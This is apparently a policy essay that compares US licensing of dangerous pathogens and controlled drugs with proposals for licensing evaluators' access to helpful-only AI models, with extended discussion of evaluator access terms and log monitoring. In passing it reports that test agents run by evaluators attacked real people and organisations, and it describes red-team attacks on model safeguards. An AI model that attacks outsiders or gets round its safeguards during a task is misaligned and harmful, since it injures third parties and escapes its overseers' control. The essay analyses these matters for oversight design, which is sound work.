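In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the select agent programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it inspected. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both have their own select agent laboratories, so the inspectors work for the same organisations as some of the scientists they inspect. The two agencies had tried to reduce this conflict of interest by leading inspections of each other's laboratories. GAO judged that this wasn't enough, because the agencies had never formally assessed all the risks of the arrangement. It contrasted this with Great Britain, where the regulator was separate from the laboratories.

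In June 2014, almost a year before the Dugway disclosure, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent other CDC laboratories anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead, potentially exposing dozens of workers. The CDC, the regulator's own organisation, had made the same kind of error that the Army was still making. This makes it harder for the inspectors to claim that such lapses only happen elsewhere, though it doesn't show that they had been lenient.

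Independence also affects how far the reassuring figures above can be trusted. Federal laboratories made up 13% of registered sites in 2024, and about 30% of cleared people worked at them. The programme that runs the inspections is also the source of the statement that most sites comply with the rules, and some possible failures would embarrass its parent agencies.

GAO also criticised how inspectors spent their time. The programme hadn't worked out which activities carried the greatest risk, and experts told GAO that inspectors put a lot of effort into counting vials and checking inventory records at the expense of other safety and security work. The two agencies also lacked a joint strategic plan. They published one in November 2018, according to the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

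### Screening people and tracking material

Counting vials can miss the theft of living material, because a thief can take a few cells on a swab and grow more while the inventory still balances. For this reason, experts told GAO that inventory checks did little to prevent theft. The regulations reflect this difficulty by requiring a running total for toxins but mostly a count of containers for pathogens. The lack of recorded thefts in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that nobody stole anything.

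Tracking is useful for preventing accidents and for finding out what happened, but a careful insider could defeat it. Transfer approvals keep live agents from going to unregistered laboratories, at least when the sender knows they are live. Inventories would have helped with Butler's vials, and entry logs helped investigators reconstruct Ivins's movements.

Screening is therefore the main safeguard against insiders, and the programme uses two kinds. The FBI check is quick and applies the same standard to everyone, but it can find only what is already in an official record. Suitability assessment can pick up warning signs that never reached a court, though it requires much more judgement and leads to many more mistakes.

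Those mistakes are hard to avoid because dangerous people are rare. If one in 5,000 of the 8,902 cleared people were dangerous, there would be about two of them. An assessment that correctly flagged 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flagged only 2% of the rest would be remarkably good for a judgement about character, but it would flag about 180 people, of whom one or two would be dangerous. Removing everyone flagged would exclude many innocent scientists, and ignoring most of the warnings would let someone like Ivins through. A laboratory can reasonably respond to a weak warning by supervising the person more closely or pausing their access while somebody looks into it.

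Clearing fewer people also lowers the risk from insiders, without anyone having to predict who is dangerous. The registration system limits the number somewhat by tying each approval to a site and its planned work. But screening would not have prevented the failure at Dugway, where trustworthy people shipped live anthrax because a test had indicated that it was dead.

Material that can't reproduce is easier to track. A gram of a toxin stays a gram until someone uses it, so weighing the stock should reveal whether any is missing. The same is true of the controlled drugs that researchers hold under a different kind of licence.

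## How research on controlled drugs is licensed and where it failed

American scientists need a licence to work with heroin, LSD or MDMA. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which grants the licence, also investigates drug crime.

In 1970 Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted way to use them safely under medical supervision. DEA's *Researcher's Manual* (2022) describes a "closed system" in which everyone who legitimately handles controlled drugs, from manufacturers to researchers, must register and account for every transaction. The system is meant to prevent diversion, the movement of licensed drugs to unlicensed use, while leaving enough for medicine and science.

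### From application to registration

A pharmacologist who wants to give LSD to rats first needs permission from the state, the university and its animal research committee. (A study in people needs an ethics board's approval and clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, to test an unapproved drug.) The pharmacologist then sends DEA an application, a CV and a protocol. eCFR's *Research protocols* requires the protocol to give the purpose of the study, the amount of the drug, the number and species of animals, the dose, the duration, the location and the plans for storing the drug securely.

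Two parts of the government review the application, on a timetable set out in the federal regulation that FindLaw reproduces:

1. DEA has 7 days to forward the application to the Department of Health and Human Services.
2. The department has 21 days, or 30 for a clinical study, to judge whether the applicant is competent and the protocol has merit. It consults DEA about preventing diversion. The FDA, which belongs to the department, does this review.
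3. If the answer is yes, DEA has 10 days to issue the registration, unless it finds legal grounds to refuse.

That adds up to 38 days, or 47 for a clinical study, if the protocol has no defects. When an agency misses a deadline, the regulation requires only that someone tell the applicant in writing.

DEA can refuse or revoke a registration if the researcher lied on the application, has a drug-related felony conviction, has lost a state licence, or has done something that makes the registration contrary to the public interest. These rules leave more to judgement than the FBI check for dangerous pathogens does. For example, DEA can refuse a researcher who has such a conviction but doesn't have to.

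The registration lasts about 12 months, while a pathogen laboratory's lasts up to three years. To renew, the researcher certifies that the protocol, drugs and amounts haven't changed. To add a drug or go beyond the approved research, the researcher must submit another protocol for the same review.

Researchers who use only drugs in Schedules II to V don't have to submit a protocol. Schedule II includes drugs with accepted medical uses, such as cocaine, methamphetamine and fentanyl, so the strictest research rules don't always apply to the drugs most likely to kill someone.

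Researchers can buy more of a drug than the quantity limit allows before the FDA reviews the extra amount. A researcher who needs more for an approved project sends DEA a request, and proof that DEA received it is enough to authorise the purchase. The FDA then decides whether the researcher may use the extra amount. It can stop the experiment, but by then the drug may already be in the laboratory, where someone could steal it.

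### Orders, records and inspections

A researcher uses DEA's Form 222, or its electronic equivalent, to buy a Schedule I or II drug. The supplier keeps the original, and the researcher keeps a copy and records on it what arrived and when. DEA gets either another copy or a separate report of the sale. A supplier must reject a form with any alteration or erasure, and a researcher who loses forms must report it immediately. A thief would usually have to falsify the supplier's and the researcher's records in the same way to hide a missing shipment.

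After delivery, this cross-check ends and the system relies on the laboratory's own records. Staff must log what they receive, use and destroy, and count the stock every two years. They must keep these records for at least two years and report thefts and significant losses. In a double-blind trial, the researcher doesn't know which packages contain the drug. The supplier holds the true figures, and the researcher completes the records when the trial ends.

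According to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017), the DEA conducts two main types of inspection, one before registration and one at routine intervals. It can also inspect a site as part of a targeted investigation. The University of Cincinnati's *DEA Site Investigation Guide* prepares scientists for questions about who has the keys, whether the locked cabinet is solidly built, how often staff count the stock and what they do after a theft. Scientists should also be ready to explain how they keep records, for example in a spreadsheet on a shared drive.

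If a researcher breaks the rules, the DEA can suspend or revoke their registration and seek civil or criminal penalties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) gives the maximum penalty for obtaining a controlled drug by fraud as four years in prison, a $30,000 fine, or both.

### Sonja Farak and the Amherst laboratory

Sonja Farak was a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory in Amherst that tested drugs for criminal cases. Chemists identify a sample by comparing it with a standard, a reference stock of a known drug. Farak consumed the laboratory's standards and stole from the samples, according to Justia's summary of *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General*, a 2018 ruling by the state's highest court. *Sonja Farak drug lab cases*, a state government page, dates her misconduct from August 2004 to January 2013. The Associated Press (2019) reported that she worked while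 high almost every day.

For more than eight years, no colleague, supervisor or inspector stopped her. Her job gave her a legitimate reason to handle what she stole. Testing also uses up the standards, so a shrinking stock would not look suspicious in itself.

To catch this kind of theft, an auditor has to compare the missing amount with the work done. Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 10 grams of a standard and ends it with 6. If its records show 1,500 tests that used a milligram each, testing accounts for 1.5 grams of the loss and 2.5 grams are unaccounted for. A chemist can still defeat this check by inventing tests, if he controls the records, or by topping up the container with something harmless to make the weight come out right. The auditor therefore needs test records that the chemist can't alter, and has to measure the standard's strength as well as its weight.

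How often a laboratory counts its stock also matters. A laboratory that counted every two years would have done so at least four times while Farak was stealing, but the counts might not have revealed the thefts if she had helped with them.

Farak pleaded guilty in 2014, but establishing how many cases she had affected took much longer. In April 2015 the state's highest court called it "imperative" to investigate the timing and scope of her misconduct. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office issued its *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto* in 2016. In 2018 the court found that members of that office had deceptively withheld evidence that could have helped defendants.

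The court dismissed the cases in two main stages. In April 2018 it dismissed those in which Farak had signed the certificate of analysis. New England Public Media (2018) cited an estimate by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of 11,162 convictions in 7,690 cases. Later that year, the court extended the dismissals to every methamphetamine case from Farak's nine years at the laboratory and every case that anyone there had analysed from 2009 until her arrest, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, one of the groups that had brought the case. By September 2019 the total was more than 24,000 convictions in 16,449 cases.

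The second wave covered tests by colleagues whom nobody had accused of stealing. The amount of drugs one person could consume was a poor guide to the harm, because most of the harm came from lost trust in the laboratory's results.

Farak was a forensic chemist, not a registered researcher with an approved protocol. Her case is therefore better evidence about how laboratories secure their drugs than about how DEA chooses researchers, and it doesn't show how often researchers divert drugs. Reports of theft and loss could provide a starting count, but they include only what laboratories notice, and Farak's thefts could have gone unrecorded for years.

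DEA's disciplinary cases are not a much better guide. DEA's list of official notices from June to early November 2026 includes 45 decisions about named individuals and businesses. Nearly all are clinicians, pharmacies or clinics, and only one, Medpharm Research, has "research" in its name. This may mean researchers rarely get into trouble, but there are also far fewer of them than doctors, and a doctor on the list could also do research.

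### One approved source of research cannabis

For several decades, DEA allowed only one organisation in the country, the University of Mississippi's National Center for Natural Products Research, to grow marijuana for researchers. The center grew it under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a federal research institute, up to a quota that DEA set. NIDA owned the stock and directed how much went to researchers. Even a scientist with a good protocol, a registration and a secure cabinet depended on what this one supplier grew.

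When Lyle Craker applied to become another grower, DEA refused. In its *Denial of Application*, the agency argued mainly that registering Craker would be contrary to the public interest and would conflict with US obligations under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty. DEA emphasised that NIDA and the health department already oversaw the growing and distribution of research marijuana for the government.

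DEA later invited applications from new growers to address problems with the supply. The Scottsdale Research Institute, which wanted to grow marijuana for its own clinical research, applied and then went to court. In its petition, the institute (2019) complained of a NIDA "monopoly" and alleged that DEA had processed none of the applications it had invited. This is one litigant's account, but members of Congress had also complained about the unprocessed applications.

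DEA proposed new rules in March 2020 and made them final that December, and they took effect in January 2021. DEA's *Controls To Enhance the Cultivation of Marihuana for Research* (2020) presents the rules as a way to register growers while complying with the treaty. By 2022, DEA had a public list of approved growers. In its manual, DEA says the aim is to have more growers and a wider variety of marijuana for researchers, effectively conceding that one supplier had not been enough.

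The treaty was more than a pretext, because DEA kept central control when it allowed new growers. Each grower must transfer the whole crop to DEA, which resells it to researchers and other registered buyers. The grower and buyer negotiate the price, and DEA adds a fee per kilogram. DEA still allows only as many growers as it considers necessary for an adequate supply. The reform ended Mississippi's monopoly on growing but gave DEA a near-monopoly on wholesale trade, so researchers still depend on a single agency for the crop.

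### Delays and the 2025 reform

Even for drugs with several suppliers, registration can be slow. *Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment*, by BrainFutures, a group that campaigns for easier access to new treatments, cites an average wait of 105 days in 2019, more than twice the 47 days that the regulation allows for a clinical study. Some of the extra time may have gone to correcting defective protocols, which isn't the agencies' fault. BrainFutures adds that some researchers give up on projects altogether. Average waiting times don't show how many, because they leave out scientists who never apply.

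The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), usually called the HALT Fentanyl Act, became law on 16 July 2025. Its main purpose was to put chemical relatives of fentanyl permanently in Schedule I. Since that would have made them harder to study, Congress also relaxed the rules for research on Schedule I drugs in general:

| Situation | Earlier rule | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
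| Researcher already registered for Schedule I or II | Wait for approval of each new Schedule I protocol | Start 30 days after sending DEA a notice |
| Researcher with no such registration | Full review of application and protocol | DEA must register the researcher or start formal refusal within 45 days |
| Research at several sites | A registration for each site | One registration for sites that one institution controls in the same city or county |
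| Adding a drug from the same schedule or a less restricted one | DEA could require a new inspection | No new inspection required, though DEA may still choose to inspect |

The first two changes apply only if the FDA has cleared the drug for investigational use, or if the federal health, defence or veterans' department conducts or funds the research. A privately funded study of LSD in rats would normally still need the full review.

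Under the 30-day rule, researchers who already have a registration can start work without additional approval if they hear nothing from DEA (BrainFutures, 2026). Previously, they had to keep waiting. The rule also covers researchers registered only for Schedule II, who have therefore never had to submit a protocol to DEA.

A researcher who uses the new route may still hold only the amount stated in the notice, but can increase it by submitting a supplementary notice with a declaration that the work is still within its original scope. The limit therefore creates a record of how much the researcher planned to hold, but nobody has to agree that the amount is reasonable.

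The Act also lets colleagues at the same institution work under one scientist's registration. The scientist gives DEA the colleagues' names and positions, and DEA has 30 days to object. If a colleague then steals drugs, DEA can treat the theft as the registered scientist's own act when deciding whether to revoke the registration. This gives the scientist a strong reason to supervise colleagues closely, but it could also tempt the scientist to keep quiet about a theft, much as Thomas Butler's prosecution may have discouraged other plague researchers from reporting missing vials.

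The government was slow to put the reform into practice. Congress gave the attorney general six months, until 16 January 2026, to write the detailed rules. In *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*, the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich published a letter from three senators who complained that no rules or guidance had followed. They asked whether DEA had set up a way to send notices electronically, and wanted an answer by 31 July. A year after the law passed, SSDP, a drug-policy group that opposes the Act's criminal provisions, said scientists were still waiting. No rule title on DEA's list of notices for June to early November mentions the new research process.

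The law may not require researchers to wait for the rules, because the Act has applied since the day it became law. A scientist could in principle send a notice by post and start work 30 days later. But a university might reasonably hesitate to rely on its own reading of the law when the agency that could disagree can also prosecute.

### A police agency as licensor

The drug and pathogen systems both require approval for particular substances and particular work, but in the drug system officials also judge whether the research is worth doing. This makes it harder to get heroin on a weak pretext of research, but it also lets officials reject unusual studies for reasons unrelated to theft.

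Limits on quantity also work better for drugs than for pathogens. If a laboratory holds 5 grams of heroin, a thief can take at most 5 grams before someone has to order more, and each new order leaves a record outside the laboratory. The same limit would do little for plague bacteria, because a thief could grow more from a stolen sample. But the pathogen programme checks everyone who could reach the material, while the HALT Fentanyl Act makes it easier for drug researchers' colleagues to work without their own registrations.

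The licensing agencies in the two systems also have different conflicts of interest. The agencies that inspect pathogen laboratories run such laboratories themselves, so they may be too lenient. DEA may be too strict. Its manual gives it two duties, to prevent diversion and to ensure an adequate supply for science, but the public is more likely to blame it for stolen heroin than for an experiment that never took place. The health department judges the science, which offsets this a little, but DEA still issues the registration.

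DEA doesn't always favour tighter control, however. In the autumn of 2026 it was defending the Trump administration's proposal to move marijuana to a different schedule, against opponents who argued that the process was flawed. Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November and were waiting for a judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). If marijuana leaves Schedule I altogether, scientists who study it will still have to register with DEA but will no longer need the agency to approve their protocols.

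## The terms of evaluator access today and what a licence would add

Whether an evaluator gets a helpful-only model depends on a voluntary European code, the developer's policy and, since the summer of 2026, the wishes of the US government. Evaluators have no equivalent of the DEA registration to apply for.

### What the EU Code asks of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the AI Act. The rules on evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models. The drafting chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

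Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires the developer to give the people who run the tests adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The Code's example is a helpful-only model, "if it exists". Testers should also get enough time (at least 20 business days for most risks) and engineering support, including help to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

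This wording lets a company argue that a particular test doesn't require a helpful-only version, and a company that has never made one has none to provide. It would still have to give testers its least restricted version, which might be the deployed model with its classifiers off. Even that version can hold back on most harmful requests, as Anthropic found in its tests of Fable 5.1.

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to qualified independent evaluators. The developer must have them test the model in addition to its own testing, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their express permission.

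A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. This exemption is sensible for minor updates, but a new model that refuses more than the reference could score lower without being less capable. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to minimise under-elicitation in their evaluations.

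The other exemption is for a developer that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must then treat the lack of an outside test as a further source of uncertainty about the model's risks. A public register of licensed evaluators would make this exemption harder to claim, because a developer would struggle to report that it had found nobody qualified if the register listed a dozen organisations.

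Both exemptions resemble conditions that Microsoft proposed in April 2025. The final text omits Microsoft's remaining condition, that the developer lack the expertise to do the work itself.

The Code's requirements for evaluators are mostly about competence. Suitable qualifications include a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work. Outside evaluators also need good information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. None of these requirements screens individuals for intent to misuse a model. The Code does call for background checks, but these guard against theft of unreleased weights and cover employees and contractors who could reach those weights or the systems that control access to them. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a helpful-only model can't reach the weights, so the checks don't seem to apply.

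The Code also does not give any particular evaluator a right to test a model. The developer appoints the evaluators, so it can reject one organisation and still comply by hiring another.

In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that participation was voluntary and the framework still incomplete. The administration's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Both measures concern dealings between developers and the government, and neither, as reported, sets terms for independent evaluators.

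### Three levels of access

The Code doesn't specify what access is appropriate for which model. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap by matching their three levels of access to three standards that the Code uses.

| Level | Standard in the Code | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best practice | Question the model, including helpful-only versions and snapshots from training, read its chain of thought, and switch classifiers on or off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
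| 2 | State of the art | Also fine-tune the model on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to words, and control how it picks them | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | More innovative methods | Also examine and change the model's internal activity, fine-tune it with their own training objective, and test its classifiers separately | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

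The first two levels come with at least 20 business days of access, and the third with more.

The argument for putting helpful-only models in the lowest level is partly indirect. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring developers to give outsiders who monitor a model after its release the versions with the fewest safety measures. They reason that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are about the same. A developer could reasonably dispute this, because a helpful-only model adds the most danger before release, though outside tests are also most useful then.

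Even the lowest level is more than some evaluators have received. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the time the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no closed model that outside evaluators had examined at the third level. They also warn that during a long test the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing something different from what it releases.

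They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Their levels are a useful vocabulary for negotiations, but a developer that offered less could still argue that it complied with the Code.

### Which outsiders have had helpful-only models

The clearest public examples are the biology experts whom OpenAI and Anthropic recruited to work with helpful-only models.

It is less clear whether government testers have had models without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses. This is unusually deep access to the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the testers also had such a model. OpenAI says that in the July 2026 cyber tests, AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled, and Irregular used a configuration with reduced safeguards.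 The model could still have refused requests in either set-up.

After those tests went wrong, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. An evaluator who covered all of this in writing would have something close to the protocol that a pharmacologist sends to DEA, but the company whose product was being tested would decide whether to approve it.

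### Access programmes for defenders

OpenAI has a much more formal system for people who protect computer networks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it as a pilot in February, alongside a new coding model. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By August, OpenAI was offering approved defenders two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, introduced in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

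The Blue tier gives members general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier gives them models trained for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes it as having safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work, which suggests that some guardrails remain. If Axios is right, approved customers can now get something close to the model AISI tested in July, which had its refusal training intact and its cyber classifiers off.

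These programmes, however, serve defenders rather than independent evaluators. A bank's security team wants a model that finds flaws in the bank's systems and touches nothing else, whereas an evaluator wants to know what the model could do for somebody who ignored such limits. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, its newest model for Red, to stay within the scope the user sets, partly by simulating the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). This training is useful to customers but could hide the behaviour an evaluator is looking for.

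GPT-6 Cyber is also a poor substitute for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. OpenAI says the Cyber model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so its scores would probably overstate what Astra can do.

The programme is still worth studying as a model for a licence. CyberScoop reports that for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements, more monitoring for rule-breaking, and more frequent check-ins with the company when a user requests something high-risk. Evaluators could work under similar conditions, although the developer would learn a lot about their tests from the check-ins.

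Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos has the same focus. O'Brien reported that the company brought Mythos 5 back in June, after a government ban, for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

### How access can disappear

The ban had taken effect about two weeks earlier. Anthropic had just unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the administration ordered it to block their use by foreign nationals, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On the day the government let Mythos 5 return, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. A rule against foreign nationals would presumably exclude most staff at a British testing institute, however carefully Britain had vetted them.

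AISI lost access in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

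AISI couldn't make up for this by testing the public version, Fable 5.1, because when its classifiers flag a hacking request, an older model usually answers instead.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American. It isn't clear whether the same policy explains the decision about Mythos 5.1 earlier that month.

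The administration soon reversed course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep testing models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that he was "very confident" about the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, so it has deep access to at least one newer model.

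The official's reason for the September request was unrelated to AISI's conduct, even though AISI's agents had attacked real people and organisations less than two months earlier. An evaluator with excellent security could lose access in the same way.

A licence alone wouldn't prevent this, because it would permit an evaluator to use a helpful-only model without obliging anyone to supply one. Cannabis researchers with DEA registrations had the same problem when they could get the plant only from the University of Mississippi, and each closed model likewise comes from a single developer. The EU Code obliges developers to give access to some outside evaluator, but it doesn't certify any evaluator as trustworthy. Reliable access would require both a licence and a duty to supply, and the duty would be hard to enforce if the developer's own government opposed it.

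### Licensing controls applied to models

The table sets out how the main controls on pathogen and drug research might apply to helpful-only models.

| Control | Equivalent for a helpful-only model | Nearest existing practice | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site registration | Approve the organisation and its test environment | The Code's requirement for good information security | Well for agents that the evaluator runs, less well for remote text access |
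| Personnel checks | Clear every named user and repeat the check regularly | Identity checks in OpenAI's programme for defenders | Well, though a determined insider could still pass |
| Protocol approval | Agree on topics, tools, internet access and conditions for stopping | OpenAI's review of requests for lowered safeguards | Well for fixed tests, poorly for open-ended ones |
| Inventory | Log all use, and register every copy of weights and sensitive transcripts | Developers' account logs, and the Code's register of where weights are stored | Better than for pathogens until someone makes a copy |
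| Inspection | Examine test environments, accounts and stored transcripts, sometimes without notice | Whatever the contract allows | Well, if the inspector is independent of the developer |
| Loss reports | Report stolen logins, leaked transcripts and models that leave the test environment | Notification case by case | Well, if honest reports don't automatically end access |
| Penalties | Suspend access, impose fines, and prosecute deliberate misuse | Loss of the account, or a claim for breach of contract | Well within one country, less well across borders |
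| Appeal | Give written reasons and an independent review | No common procedure | Well, but only if decisions take days |

Developers and evaluators could put many of these controls into contracts. Hurel and colleagues suggest how, in a paper that Google supported. They sort protective measures into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Under familiar computer security principles, evaluators should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and keep as little data as possible.

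Hurel and colleagues also list seven kinds of security failure that such measures should address: model theft, rebuilding a model's abilities from its outputs, tampering, getting past the safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the project. An evaluator could use these categories to report incidents to a licensing body, though the list would need an eighth for models that attack outsiders on their own.

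A licence would add an authority outside the contract between developer and evaluator. That authority could vet an evaluator once for several developers, punish misuse more severely than by closing an account, and hear complaints from either side. Under a contract alone, the developer usually vets the evaluator and decides whether to end its access, and may want to end it because of what the evaluator reported.

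#### Time limits

Timing may be the hardest part to copy from existing licences. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, while DEA's normal review of a clinical protocol takes up to 47 days and even the faster route under the HALT Fentanyl Act requires a 30-day wait. If a licensing body took that long to approve each test plan, the developer could release the model before the test began. The body would have to clear organisations, people and standard types of test in advance, and review only unusual requests separately.

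Changes to the plan would raise the same problem, because evaluators who find something unexpected may want to try a new tool or topic that afternoon. A licence could let them make most changes within broad limits, as long as they notify the authority at the same time, and require advance approval for only a few, such as connecting an agent to the internet.

#### Incident reports

Present arrangements leave the timing of incident reports unclear. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but told OpenAI about the OpenAI model's part in it on 3 August. It may have needed those six days to work out which model had done what. Irregular reported its own incident to OpenAI on 29 July. The rule for lost pathogens, which requires an immediate report and details within a week, would have suited AISI's case. An early warning could have let OpenAI check whether the same model was misbehaving elsewhere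 while AISI was still investigating.

### Hosted models, copied weights and saved answers

A model on the developer's servers is easier to control than a vial of plague bacteria. The developer can record every request as it arrives, without relying on the evaluator's records, and can end access within seconds. A pathogen laboratory might not discover a theft until its next count, if ever, and would still have to find the stolen bacteria.

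Limits on quantity are less useful for helpful-only models than for drugs, because one answer may be enough to do harm. A cap on requests would mainly hinder distillation and limit what a thief could do with a stolen login before someone noticed.

Once someone copies the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, these advantages disappear. A licence to hold helpful-only weights should therefore be separate from a licence to query the model, and much harder to get. Few evaluators would need it, since they can do almost everything described in this debate on the developer's servers.

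Saved answers are harder to deal with, because the evaluator needs some of them to write a report, and revoking the login afterwards doesn't get them back. At best, the developer can keep the most dangerous transcripts on its servers and record who has read them. Leaked answers add less danger as open-weight models catch up, whereas a stolen pathogen can stay just as dangerous for decades.

A developer could also abuse the power to cut off access immediately by suspending an evaluator who was about to find something embarrassing and calling it a security precaution. In a 20-day test, a two-week suspension would use up at least half the time, even if the evaluator were later cleared. A fair procedure could allow immediate suspension, require a written reason by the next day, and give an independent reviewer a few days to decide. If the reviewer found the suspension unjustified, the evaluator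 would get the lost time back before the release.

### Who can read the evaluator's logs

To check for misuse, someone has to read the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers. But a test is more trustworthy when the developer can't read it. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, which would improve the score without necessarily making the model safer. It could also patch the attacks that worked without fixing the underlying weakness, or work out what the evaluator suspects and prepare a reply.

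The European Commission sided with the evaluators on this point. Under the Code, a developer needs the evaluator's permission to analyse inputs and outputs as well as to store them, so even a classifier that scans a request without storing it seems to need consent. Yet the Code also requires developers to protect the model with appropriate security measures when they grant deeper access, and monitoring is an obvious one.

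The evaluator's consent could reconcile the two rules, but a developer could make consent a condition of access, leaving the evaluator little choice. The developer could probably record the time of each session, the account and the number of requests without asking, because these are not inputs or outputs. Those records might be enough to reveal a stolen login, though not a dangerous question.

People are suspicious of such logs, as a dispute over Daybreak Blue shows. In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen safeguards, even if they had chosen not to share it. Security researchers objected that the company might train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data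 only to prevent misuse.

That answer might satisfy a security firm, but it wouldn't satisfy an evaluator. Using the evaluator's successful attacks to improve the safeguards counts as preventing misuse, and it is legitimate once the test is over. If the developer does it during the test, the evaluator is measuring safeguards that change in response to the measurements.

One solution is to keep the logs inside the company but restrict them to a security team that doesn't train models. This is cheap, and the team already knows how to spot misuse. But the evaluator has to trust that the logs stay with that team, and senior managers may be able to override the restriction. Another solution is to let the evaluator keep the logs and hand them over only after an incident. That protects the test but gives a dishonest evaluator control of the evidence.

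A third party could hold the logs instead. The arrangement might work like this:

1. Before the test, the evaluator gives the log holder a confidential plan that lists the topics, tools and people involved.
2. During the test, the log holder receives an encrypted copy of every request and answer. The developer keeps only the account, the time and the amount of use.
3. Software run by the log holder compares the requests with the plan and flags anything outside it.
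4. A cleared reviewer reads the flagged requests and can suspend the account while the evaluator explains them.
5. The developer sees the contents only if the reviewer finds misuse or an incident that it needs to fix. The log holder deletes the rest after an agreed period.

Review time depends mostly on how predictable the test is. When Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards, it sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of work. If the software flagged 0.5% of them and a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged request, the review would take less than three hours. In open-ended research, where the plan is vague, the software might flag 20%, and the review would take about 108 hours, longer than the test itself. (Both rates are invented.) A reviewer could read a random sample of the flagged requests instead, but would miss some misuse.

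The third party wouldn't make the test completely confidential either. The model has to process each request in readable form on the developer's servers, so the developer could secretly keep a copy. Secure hardware of the kind researchers have used for private tests could prevent this, but it doesn't yet work for the largest models.

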